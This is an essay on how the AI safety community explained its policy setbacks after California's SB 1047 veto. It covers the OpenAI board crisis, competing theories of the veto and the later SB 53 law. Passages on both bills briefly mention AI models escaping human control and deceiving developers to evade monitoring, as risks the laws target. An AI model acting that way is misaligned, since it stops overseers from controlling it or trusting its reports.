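# How the AI safety community explained its own policy setbacks after the SB 1047 veto

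## The setbacks, and who tried to explain them

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, advocates, funders and writers, with no common leadership, who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. For most of its history it focused on technical research and debate among specialists. Governments began to take up its warnings only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and policy advanced quickly over the following year. Between November 2023 and February 2025, the community suffered three public defeats: a failed attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive, the veto of a California bill known as SB 1047, and a change of administration in Washington that undid much of the federal policy the community had welcomed. Within days of the veto, its members were asking what had gone wrong, and they still disagreed in 2026.

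Many of them came to the subject through effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good. Some effective altruists concluded that lowering the risk of human extinction, including extinction through AI, did more good per dollar than almost anything else. So EA became an early source of money and staff for AI safety, when few others would fund it. The movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), made a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. The EA and AI safety communities only partly overlap. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known scientists to warn of catastrophe, came from university research on neural networks.

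### From Bletchley to the OpenAI board

The high point came in the autumn of 2023. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. A rule like this, which applies only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, is called a compute threshold. Two days later the British government opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that acknowledged the possibility of catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute, a public body to test advanced models.

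The first setback followed about two weeks later. OpenAI was controlled by a nonprofit board that had a duty to humanity and no duty to maximise the company's value. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no details. The four remaining directors were the company's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, the entrepreneur Adam D'Angelo, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who both had ties to EA.

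Over the weekend the board named Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. Shear said he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job, and that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement on safety. By Monday about 500 of some 700 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. Readers on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, were by then arguing over how much EA as a whole would be blamed.

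### What SB 1047 would have done

California's bill began before the crisis at OpenAI. In *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary* (2025), Michaël Trazzi traces it to conversations about AI safety that Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, held as early as March 2023. Wiener published a statement of intent that September and introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. FastDemocracy's legislative record, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), lists ten amended versions between March and August, so critics and defenders were often describing different texts.

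The final version of the bill applied only to very large models. According to AGORA's archive copy of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a "covered model" was one whose training used more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's order, and cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned such a model, or trained it further on new data, came under the same rules if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The cost test was a concession. Trazzi explains that the early bill would have covered more and more models as computing grew cheaper, and that the $100 million floor was added in June to prevent this. From 2027, a state agency was to update the definition every year, subject to the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models, according to the California Legislature's official print.

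SB 1047 defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; the same scale of loss from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it; or other harm of comparable severity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

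Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, build in the means to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol describing how the company would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown. The company had to follow the protocol and publish it, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety. Before release, the company had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. Independent auditors would check compliance every year from 2026, and a senior executive would sign an annual statement.

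The digest in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) also lists duties and institutions beyond the developers' own safety work. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer meant to train a covered model. Employees who reported dangers would have been protected from retaliation, the attorney general could have sued, and a consortium would have planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research. The digest also shows that Wiener dropped two provisions before the final text. An earlier version required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury and created a Frontier Model Division inside the state government to receive the certifications.

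In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who had followed the bill for months, wrote that it required little more than having a safety policy, disclosing it and keeping to it. That somewhat understates the bill, which would also have banned the release of any model that carried an unreasonable risk and made audits compulsory.

### Supporters, opponents and the vote

Senator Scott Wiener's office listed three sponsors of the bill in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security Action California, a progressive group concerned with how widely the gains from technology are shared. Only the first came from the AI safety community itself. Hinton and Bengio also backed the bill, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, several other unions and more than 120 employees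 of leading AI companies. The June analysis by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), opened with a statement by current and former employees of leading AI companies, who named human extinction among the possible results of losing control of AI.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Trazzi attributes Anthropic's middle course to pressure from employees who wanted the bill and from its investor Amazon, which disliked the rule that cloud providers must vet their customers. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li also opposed the bill. So did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, who represented San Francisco, although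 members of Congress seldom comment on bills in the California legislature.

Scott Kohler and Ian Klaus of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank with no stake in the bill, describe the dispute in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (2024). Opponents called the feared catastrophes fantasies and warned of lost competitiveness. They also argued that national security was a federal matter and that the bill would leave more immediate problems, such as disinformation and discrimination, unsolved. Supporters answered that the bill mostly made binding what companies had already promised to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. Kohler and Klaus add a legal point that few on either side emphasized, which is that developers already owe the public reasonable care under ordinary negligence law, so the amended bill would largely have spelled out an existing duty.

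Open-weight models, which companies such as Meta publish for anyone to download and modify, caused the most confusion. Opponents said the bill would require a kill switch for them, but the final text required developers to be able to shut down only the models and copies they controlled, not those that others had downloaded. The duty of reasonable care did extend to modified copies, however, and Trazzi, who sympathises with the bill, grants that this gave Meta a reason to hold back its releases.

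The Senate first passed the bill by 32 to 1 on 21 May 2024. The Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 on 28 August, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9 the next day. Scott Alexander's *SB 1047 Our Side Of The Story* (2024), a widely read account from the supporters' camp, gives slightly incorrect figures of 49 to 15 and 29 to 9 for the August votes. The bill passed the Assembly comfortably, but most bills in the same day's journal drew no opposition. The legislature did not override the veto, which would have required two thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly.

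Public opinion, like the legislature, favoured the bill, though the margin depended on who wrote the poll question. The sponsors cited support from 77% of California voters. According to Alexander, a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on found 62% in favour and 25% against.

### The veto message

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that a state law might be warranted if Congress did nothing, but he objected to the bill's design. He argued that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether people would use a system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive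 data, and that it would hold large models to strict standards even for "the most basic functions". He added that regulation had to rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of experts to help design new safeguards. Its best-known member was Fei-Fei Li, whom Fortune (2024) described as a vocal opponent of the bill and whose AI company had raised $230 million. Newsom signed a narrower transparency law, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto, on 29 September 2025 (Stanford Law School, *California's Disclosure Gambit*).

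By then the federal government had changed direction. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later signed his own, which prioritized American dominance in AI. On 11 February Vice President J. D. Vance told the Paris AI Action Summit, a successor to the Bletchley meeting, that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that hand-wringing over safety would not win the future. Some of SB 1047's opponents now held office. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, became the White House's senior policy adviser on AI. But Musk, who had endorsed the bill, was also close to the new president.

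### The first reactions, and the post-mortems that followed

Hardly any of the bill's supporters believed Newsom's explanation for the veto. Wiener complained that Newsom faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and had offered none of this advice while the bill could still be amended. In a paragraph-by-paragraph response to the veto message, Mowshowitz argued that Newsom would have been more likely to veto a bill that also covered small models, and pointed out that Newsom had publicly worried about a chilling effect weeks earlier. He suspected that the real reason was concern for the industry, successful lobbying or presidential ambition.

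Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just finished two years' leave at OpenAI, had endorsed the bill in *In Support of SB 1047*. In *Sad times for AI safety*, he called Newsom's explanation for the veto disingenuous and wrote that neither side took it seriously. Alexander doubted that anyone held the view Newsom professed.

At least one reader, who signed as Shmi, sided with Newsom on this point in the comments under Aaronson's post, arguing that rules for large models alone would reward companies for packing the same capabilities into small ones. Another reader fairly complained that Mowshowitz had passed over the governor's demand for empirical evidence. Mowshowitz responded to that part of Newsom's statement by pointing out that the bill would have required just the sort of safety protocols Newsom said he wanted, which doesn't address the question of evidence.

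The reactions did engage with Newsom's message on whether the law should regulate models or their uses. Mowshowitz argued that rules on use cannot prevent a catastrophe, because a sufficiently general model can be used for any purpose once it exists, and nobody can enforce restrictions once its weights are public. Alexander made the same point with an example: if terrorists adapt an open model for an attack, they are the users the rule would have to restrain. The argument is strong for deliberate misuse and for systems that escape control, but weaker for the harms that take up most of Newsom's message, such as bad decisions in sensitive settings, where the user is often a hospital or a utility that obeys the law.

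Aaronson's post also discussed two of the setbacks together. OpenAI had just revealed its plan to free itself from nonprofit control, and he wrote that many people now thought the old board's fears about Altman had been vindicated. He thought it was a shame that the directors had not managed to explain those fears at the time.

Early in 2025, Drake Thomas listed on the forum LessWrong what had happened since the veto, and asked whose predictions had held up and what post-mortems people had. Thomas thought the bill's passage through the legislature was weak evidence of support, because the legislature passes many bills. One person, who had evidently been gathering endorsements for the bill, replied to an aside about whether Musk's company xAI had taken a position of its own, but did not answer Thomas's main question.

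Fuller explanations appeared piecemeal in 2025 and 2026, in newsletters and in essays on LessWrong and the EA Forum. Their evidence is uneven. People who worked on the bill often speak anonymously or through friends. Alexander's account relies on unnamed sources in the campaign, except for one link he could vouch for himself, which was that a former girlfriend had once explained AI risk to a state senator. Trazzi interviewed critics of the bill whose objections he considered valid, but cut them from the film to keep to the story. None of the early pieces draws on anyone inside the governor's office, where the decision was made.

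Most of the writers also took the defeat as support for a strategy they already favoured. Mowshowitz had long argued for rules aimed at the largest models, and after the veto he urged a return to them. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed the bill, advised its supporters to break it into smaller pieces and to stay away from unions and campaigners against disinformation. Accounts from writers who changed course because of the veto would be better evidence, but there are few of them.

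## Why SB 1047 failed: too bold, too timid or out-lobbied

Supporters and critics of SB 1047 have offered three main explanations for the veto. Some think the bill demanded more than was politically feasible in 2024. Others think the campaign played down its real concern, demanding so little that politicians could not take the danger seriously. A third view is that the bill's content hardly mattered because its opponents had influence with the governor. The first view implies that the next campaign should ask for less, while the second implies that it should ask for more.

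### Too bold

Soon after the fight over the bill ended, Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, assessed the damage in *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto*. Before the bill, advocates could present safety policy as a common-sense precaution that would do no harm if the dangers proved unreal. Leicht thought this pitch had helped to win unlikely supporters, such as British and German conservatives. SB 1047 then united industry, open-source advocates and sceptical academics in public opposition, so any politician who later took up the cause had to expect a fight. He also thought AI safety policy would never again face such favourable conditions, because in 2024 its supporters were organised and its opponents were not. Signing the bill would have polarised the debate too, but Leicht thought the veto left the community with all the harms of polarisation and no law.

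Leicht thought the veto itself did damage, because it let other governments say that if even rich, regulation-friendly California had found such a bill too costly, they could not afford one either. Supporters had made this worse by calling the bill minimal, since the failure of a minimal bill suggests that the case for it was weak. Leicht also thought Newsom's veto message had made compute thresholds harder to defend, whatever Newsom's real motives, because opponents of the next bill could quote it.

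Leicht did not call the strategy behind SB 1047 a mistake from the start, but he was more critical two months later. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) argued that the policy window ChatGPT had opened was too small for safety advocates' ambitions. In his view, laws against dangers that do not yet exist impose paperwork immediately without visibly improving anyone's life. Advocates also have to describe those dangers vividly, and they lose credibility if the dangers are slow to arrive. His example was AI-assisted pathogen design, which some officials came to see as more urgent than the evidence then justified. He would have focused on the AI Safety Institutes, which could build expertise against far less resistance, and postponed binding rules until the risks were easier to see.

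That advice assumes a second chance will come. Leicht granted that anyone who thought this was the only chance should, if anything, have pushed harder, and that his argument weakens if AI can become very dangerous without smaller accidents happening first. He also acknowledged that the institutes were not immune to politics. In June 2025 the Trump administration removed the word "safety" from the name of the American institute.

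Others thought the bill had gone too far, but by less. One of its drafters told a friend, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, that it had been slightly too controversial and might have passed in a somewhat weaker form. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, objected to its breadth. In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional the day after the veto, he pointed out that the bill combined liability, customer checks at data centres, a new auditing industry with its own regulator, whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster, and that only liability had received much public debate. He suggested taking up audits, whistleblower protection or transparency separately, and bet that serious work on any one of them would produce something sensible.

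Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the bill was already a compromise. He said supporters had watered it down, but the large technology companies had ignored the concessions and kept predicting ruin. He asked which opponents would have dropped their opposition if the bill had been slightly weaker, and said it was up to Ball to show that any existed.

The events of August 2024 bear him out in part. That month, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund described the amendments on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in an episode titled *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*. Developers now had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, rather than give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause it. Wiener had also dropped the pricing rules for cloud providers. The changes won over the podcast's host, who had wavered, and brought Anthropic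 close to an endorsement. OpenAI came out against the bill anyway, and Ball stayed opposed. But Ball was proposing a narrower bill rather than a weaker one. Even a mild bill attracts the opponents of each of its parts, so a bill with only one part would face fewer of them.

### Too timid

Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction through AI, drew the opposite lesson to his friend's. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he recalls advising the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to write stronger rules. The resulting bill, as he describes it, more or less required companies to file annual safety reports. He thinks people notice that someone who really believed everyone was going to die would hardly respond with a reporting requirement, so they suspect another motive. In this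 case they suspected regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the companies it is meant to restrain. Soares quotes J. D. Vance, who said that regulation would "entrench the tech incumbents", and Senator Ted Cruz, who said it would put the United States behind China. Soares thinks both men were talking about rules for an ordinary young industry because nobody had made them see the bill as a response to a greater danger.

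His evidence that plain speaking works is mostly the reception of a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Even the friend who had helped draft SB 1047 admitted that the endorsements were upsetting their own sense of the Overton window, the range of views people can voice in politics without being dismissed, but added that what worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023. Most of the elected officials he and Yudkowsky approached declined to comment, and praising a book is less politically risky than voting for a law.

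Soares also understates the bill, which went well beyond reporting by banning unreasonably risky models. Legislators had been warned about extinction at the start of the Assembly staff's analysis. The suspicion of regulatory capture also depended little on the bill's text. Alexander observes that opponents kept calling the bill a plot by the big AI companies even after three of those companies had opposed it. Newsom's message vetoing the bill does not mention capture.

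In the comments on the post, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety research group Redwood Research, objected that a stricter bill would have been easier to attack and that fewer people would have seen it as a step in the right direction. He asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it because it was stronger, and wrote that the AI companies and investors who had lobbied against it, and had probably persuaded Newsom, surely would not have. He also thought that lawmakers in Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved.

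Soares replied that he had wanted a bill that dealt openly with the threat of extinction, not the same bill with a few more restrictions. He recalled telling the drafters that his version was less likely to pass but would do more good for the public conversation, though he acknowledged that this might be hindsight. He thought SB 1047's effect on that conversation had been somewhere between neutral and quite bad, because the bill implied that annual reports could more or less handle the problem.

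With that concession, timidity no longer explains the veto. The remaining claim is about what the campaign should have tried to achieve, and Senator Scott Wiener disagreed with Soares about that. On the day of the veto, Wiener's office said the debate had "dramatically advanced the issue of AI safety on the international stage". Neither man offered a way to measure the effect.

### Out-lobbied

Alexander explains the defeat without faulting the bill. The legislature and the public supported it, but Governor Newsom owed favours to its opponents. Alexander puts the investor Ron Conway first among them. Conway helped rally the technology industry behind Newsom during the 2021 recall election and gave $200,000 of his own money. Alexander also names the billionaires Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan, and suspects that Andreessen Horowitz, the loudest opponent, was not the most influential. He thinks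 these people won because they had spent decades building political influence. The AI safety community had not existed that long, and it cared about too many other things to help a governor through a recall.

This would explain why the governor vetoed a bill the legislature had passed, although legislators can also vote for a bill because they expect the governor to veto it. The evidence is circumstantial. Alexander writes that Conway "apparently" lobbied against the bill, and admits he doesn't fully understand why.

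Wiener's recollections give the theory some indirect support. On the *Scaling Laws* podcast (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), he said that he texted an outline of the bill to investors and technology executives in 2023 and heard almost nothing back. He then sent a draft to several people who later opposed the bill, and some of them called it reasonable. There was little debate for about three months after he introduced it, until a few prominent accounts on X that favour developing AI as fast as possible attacked it. If people who had accepted an early draft later opposed a milder final text, something other than the text must have changed their minds. But Wiener doesn't name any of them, and he is not a neutral witness.

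Alexander's evidence of public support is the poll that put it at 62%. That poll is better evidence than most because Daniel Colson, who heads the advocacy group AI Policy Institute (AIPI), worked out the questions with Ball, according to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. Polls for the bill's own side found more support. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reported 80% nationally. Wiener later said the joint polling had shown nearly 80%, which is closer to the sponsors' own figure for California. The *August 2024 Statewide Survey Polling Memo* (2024) reported only 28% of likely voters in favour and 46% against, after pollsters told them that "burdensome regulations like SB 1047" might drive companies and jobs out of California.

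Support for the bill could fall from 62% to 28% with a change in a poll's wording, so few voters can have held a firm opinion. Wiener told his interviewers that people did not care about AI as much as about housing or healthcare. Newsom could therefore expect to lose few votes by vetoing the bill, whereas his donors were certain to remember if he signed it. The polls are poor evidence that the bill had political strength, but they make it more plausible that lobbying decided its fate.

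### A stock-market test

Alexander also tried to use share prices to check whether the bill would have done the harm its opponents predicted. If the bill would have cut a company's value by a fraction *D*, and investors put the chance of a signature at *p*, the share price before the decision already included an expected loss of *p* × *D*. A veto removes that loss, so the price should rise by about the same amount.

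The day before the veto, prediction markets gave the bill a 33% chance of becoming law, so the veto should have raised share prices by about a third of the loss that investors expected from the bill. Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average, about the same as the Nasdaq index. Alexander compares this with Uber, whose shares rose 35% when California's voters exempted it from a law on gig workers. He concludes that investors expected next to no harm from SB 1047.

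The test can detect only large effects. If the bill had threatened 30% of these companies' value, the veto should have raised their share prices by about 10%, which would have been obvious. A 10% loss implies a rise of 3.3%, which would probably have stood out across four companies at once. But a 1% loss implies a rise of only 0.33%, and shares like these often move more than that on a day without news. For a company worth $3 trillion, roughly Nvidia's value at the time, a 1% loss is $30 billion. The share prices are therefore evidence against predictions of ruin, but they don't rule out costs in the billions.

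Other companies also had more to fear from the bill than these four. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares, Meta was not in the sample, and much of the opposition concerned start-ups. Alexander replies that harm to start-ups would have hurt Nvidia, which sells them chips, and that Nvidia rose by less than the index. But Nvidia's biggest customers were the large cloud companies. In any case, a bill that is cheap to obey can still be too bold politically if enough influential people believe it is expensive or fear what might follow it.

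### What SB 53 adds

Soares concedes that he and his friend each read the veto as support for what they already believed, so it "didn't actually discriminate" between their views. An event that is likely under both theories does little to show which is right. The prediction markets implied a 67% chance of a veto. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance was 75% under the too-bold theory and 70% under the too-timid theory. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should then, after the veto, favour the too-bold theory by only 52 to 48.

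The passage of SB 53 a year later is more informative, because the same senator sent the same governor a different bill. Wiener said he restarted with the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, whistleblower protection and the CalCompute cluster, and waited for the expert group Newsom had appointed. The Senate passed this early version 37 to 0. After the experts reported in June 2025, he added transparency requirements. *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes how the resulting bill differed from SB 1047.

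| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Further test | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million, for the main duties |
| Safety policy | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
| Models that pose an unreasonable risk | No release | No ban, but published summaries of risk assessments |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
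| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Customer checks by computing clusters | Required | Not required |
| Largest fine for developers | 10% of the computing cost of training, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, for staff who handle safety risks |
| CalCompute | Yes | Yes |

Several of the cuts to SB 53 came only in the summer of 2025. Before then, the bill would have required audits from 2030, allowed fines of up to $10 million and set the revenue threshold at $100 million. Although SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047, it describes the AI safety community's central fear more directly. Its definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes a model that evades its developer's control, and companies must report certain cases in which a model deceives them to escape monitoring.

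Companies fought SB 53 less than SB 1047. *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that Anthropic endorsed the bill, Meta called it "a positive step" and OpenAI said it was pleased. Two trade associations still asked for a veto, and Andreessen Horowitz complained that the law regulated how companies develop the technology. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published that September, found that lobbyists had stopped using opinion pieces and were working mostly in Wiener's office. OpenAI had asked Newsom to count companies as compliant if they signed a European code of practice or an agreement with a federal agency. The Assembly approved the final text 57 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. In *Governor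 Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), Newsom presented the law as the product of his own experts' work, and the three leaders of the expert group, including Fei-Fei Li, praised it.

At first glance, this supports those who thought SB 1047 was too bold. Wiener himself says the earlier bill was a liability law, which "didn't fly", while SB 53 is largely a transparency law. SB 53 contains two of the three measures Ball had recommended; the third, audits, was dropped along the way. Ball, who had meanwhile served as a White House adviser, told Transformer before the final vote that he was about 75% confident the bill would be signed.

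Leicht's forecasts were less accurate. He feared the veto had tainted the compute threshold, but it came back unchanged in SB 53, which Newsom signed. He was right that the opposition would be better organised. In August 2025 Meta set up its own political fund, and Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman backed another, Leading the Future, but the money did not stop SB 53.

Newsom's signing of SB 53 also strengthens the suspicion that his stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 were not the real ones. He had faulted SB 1047 for covering only the largest and most expensive models. SB 53 has the same threshold and exempts all but the richest companies from most of its duties, so that objection applies to it at least as well. The difference was that the companies had less to lose from SB 53, as the lobbying theory would predict. The theory is less useful for explaining Conway's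 part. Transformer had suggested that he might persuade Newsom to veto SB 53 too, but he either did not try very hard or failed.

SB 53's passage is awkward for Soares's argument but does not refute it. The bill is much closer than SB 1047 to the kind of reporting bill that he thinks makes people suspicious. But he had never promised that candour would get a bill signed, and Transformer, which thought SB 53 worth passing, doubted that it was strong enough to protect against existential risks. In February 2026 Wiener recommended SB 53 as a national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

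Comparing the two bills can't settle why SB 1047 failed, because too much else changed between them. By the time of the second bill, Newsom could cite a report from his own experts, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund was no longer a sponsor. The US Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, which left room for California to act. Newsom also signed every bill that Wiener sent him in 2025, which had never happened before. Boldness and lobbying are also hard to treat as rival explanations, since the weaker text was one reason the companies lobbied less. A demanding bill gives well-connected people a reason to call the governor, and whether he listens depends partly on what he owes them.

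## Whether ties to effective altruism, Democrats and AI companies did the damage

Some people in the AI safety community suspect that its ties to effective altruism, the Democratic Party and AI companies turned politicians against the cause, and that these ties mattered more than the text of SB 1047 or the lobbying against it. Opponents have used all three ties to attack the community, but it is much harder to find a decision that would have gone the other way without those ties.

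### Effective altruism

A year before the OpenAI board crisis, EA had been through a worse scandal. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Commentators connected the two events within days of OpenAI's board dismissing Sam Altman. *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts, 2023) quoted Brian Armstrong, the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, who wrote that if this was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had just destroyed $80 billion of value. ("Decel" is an insult for people who want to slow AI down.) Roberts said it was hard to know how much EA had contributed, but thought the affair would make the movement even less popular.

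The news site Semafor was less cautious and wrote that EA's followers seemed "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms". The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, replied that this was a stretch. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley did have deep ties to EA, and Lovely attacked OpenAI for claiming that none of its directors were effective altruists. But Semafor had also linked Adam D'Angelo to EA, mainly because he had worked with Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Open Philanthropy, and sat on the board of Moskovitz's company. D'Angelo's name had never appeared on the EA Forum, while Toner's had appeared 87 times. He and Ilya Sutskever, two of the four directors who fired Altman, had each co-founded a company worth billions, so inexperience picked up from EA can hardly explain why the dismissal went so badly. Lovely pointed instead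 to Microsoft's backing of Altman and to a planned sale of employees' shares, at a valuation of $86 billion, that the dismissal had derailed.

Lovely's argument defends EA more convincingly against blame for bungling Altman's removal than against blame for the decision to remove him. Four of the six directors voted for removal, and they would not have had a majority without Toner and McCauley. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI. *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors* quotes its findings that the board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

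On the EA Forum, Wei Dai, a computer scientist, wrote that EA had "tried to 'play politics'" with Altman. By his account, EA lent Altman money and credibility in exchange for a board seat, without good reason to trust him, and then mostly refrained from criticising him. Toner even apologised for mild criticism in an academic paper, but the board then fired Altman without warning. Dai was unsure whether the lesson was to play politics better or less.

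One commenter argued in a long reply that the directors never had much chance. Altman had co-founded OpenAI, designed its structure and helped choose its board, so they had only the power he gave them. Another commenter thought they could have asked early on why he was giving it to them, or stayed outside the company, where they would have been free to criticise it. Elsewhere, someone argued that OpenAI had not given the board seat away but traded it for money and, more importantly, for an endorsement that attracted recruits and disarmed potential critics. If that is right, the relationship was already doing AI safety some harm years before the crisis.

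Scott Alexander, himself an effective altruist, doubted that anyone should learn much from a single dramatic event. In *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* (2024), he compared the advice effective altruists received after the FTX and OpenAI scandals. After FTX, people told them to call out a deceptive chief executive even without conclusive proof, insist on strong boards, and stay quiet in a scandal until a lawyer advised otherwise. After OpenAI, people told them that nobody should accuse a chief executive without proof, that strong boards are dangerous, and that they should have given their side of the story at once. Alexander concluded that a movement that reacts as strongly as it can to each disaster will alternate between opposite mistakes. He argued that it should base its judgement on many cases and adjust only slightly after any one of them. One EA Forum reader called the passage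 an annoying straw man of the criticism EA had faced.

In Alexander's example, someone gives equal credence to two theories, one that puts the chance of a laboratory leak causing a pandemic at 33% per decade and one that puts it at 10%. That person should put the overall chance at about 21%. Proof that Covid-19 came from a laboratory would raise it to only 27.5%, too small a change to justify a new policy. But the same proof would raise confidence in the first theory from 50% to 76%. A single event can therefore matter a good deal to people choosing between theories, as people writing post-mortems are. He also makes exceptions for events that expose a deeper flaw in someone's picture of the world.

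FTX and OpenAI may have exposed a weakness in effective altruism. In Lovely's view, the movement relied too much on heroic individuals and too little on sound institutions. That criticism fits both Bankman-Fried, whom the movement trusted, and Altman, whom OpenAI's nonprofit board could not restrain.

In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht traces the trouble to EA's early decision, made before either scandal, to be an elite movement with little to offer the general public. AI safety inherited EA's organisations, leaders and style of argument. People tell pollsters they favour safety rules, but they don't list AI safety among the issues that matter most to them. Opponents can appeal to things voters do care about, such as economic growth, American supremacy and dislike of bureaucracy.

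Yet the elite approach also produced the community's early successes. Leicht credits meetings with prominent safety advocates for Rishi Sunak's decisions, as British prime minister, to found an AI Safety Institute and hold the Bletchley summit. He says such briefings lost their influence once politicians believed they understood AI and aides could look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047.

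The AI researcher Richard Ngo described a similar mismatch in a talk at an EA conference in Boston, shortly before the 2024 election. He divided the history of EA and AI safety into three waves. Until about 2013, people developed ideas, which rewarded original thinking. Then they founded organisations, and a few huge successes could make up for many failures. In the third wave, which included FTX's collapse, ChatGPT and the safety summits, they began to affect whole countries, where a big mistake does as much harm as a big success does good. As a warning, Ngo cited environmentalism, which he blames for worsening climate change by blocking nuclear power. If he is right, EA's name is a smaller problem than the habits people learned in the first two waves, which a new name wouldn't change.

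In *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, Tom Barnes tentatively preferred that AI safety grow within the AI research community while EA grew in other causes. A commenter on *EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma* suggested that some people call themselves "EA adjacent" rather than EAs because listeners discount a declared member's views, much as they would discount a Yankees fan's prediction that the Yankees will win.

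*The soul of EA is in trouble* argues that nobody has to advertise the connection between EA and AI safety, but that disparaging EA also disparages AI safety, because intelligent outsiders will link the two anyway. Arden Koehler, who runs the website of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* (2025) that her team should keep explicitly teaching EA's ideas and sending people to the community. William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, noted in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) that some saw EA as a legacy movement that would fade as AI safety grew. He wanted it instead to take up neglected questions about advanced AI, such as the welfare of AI systems and the concentration of human power.

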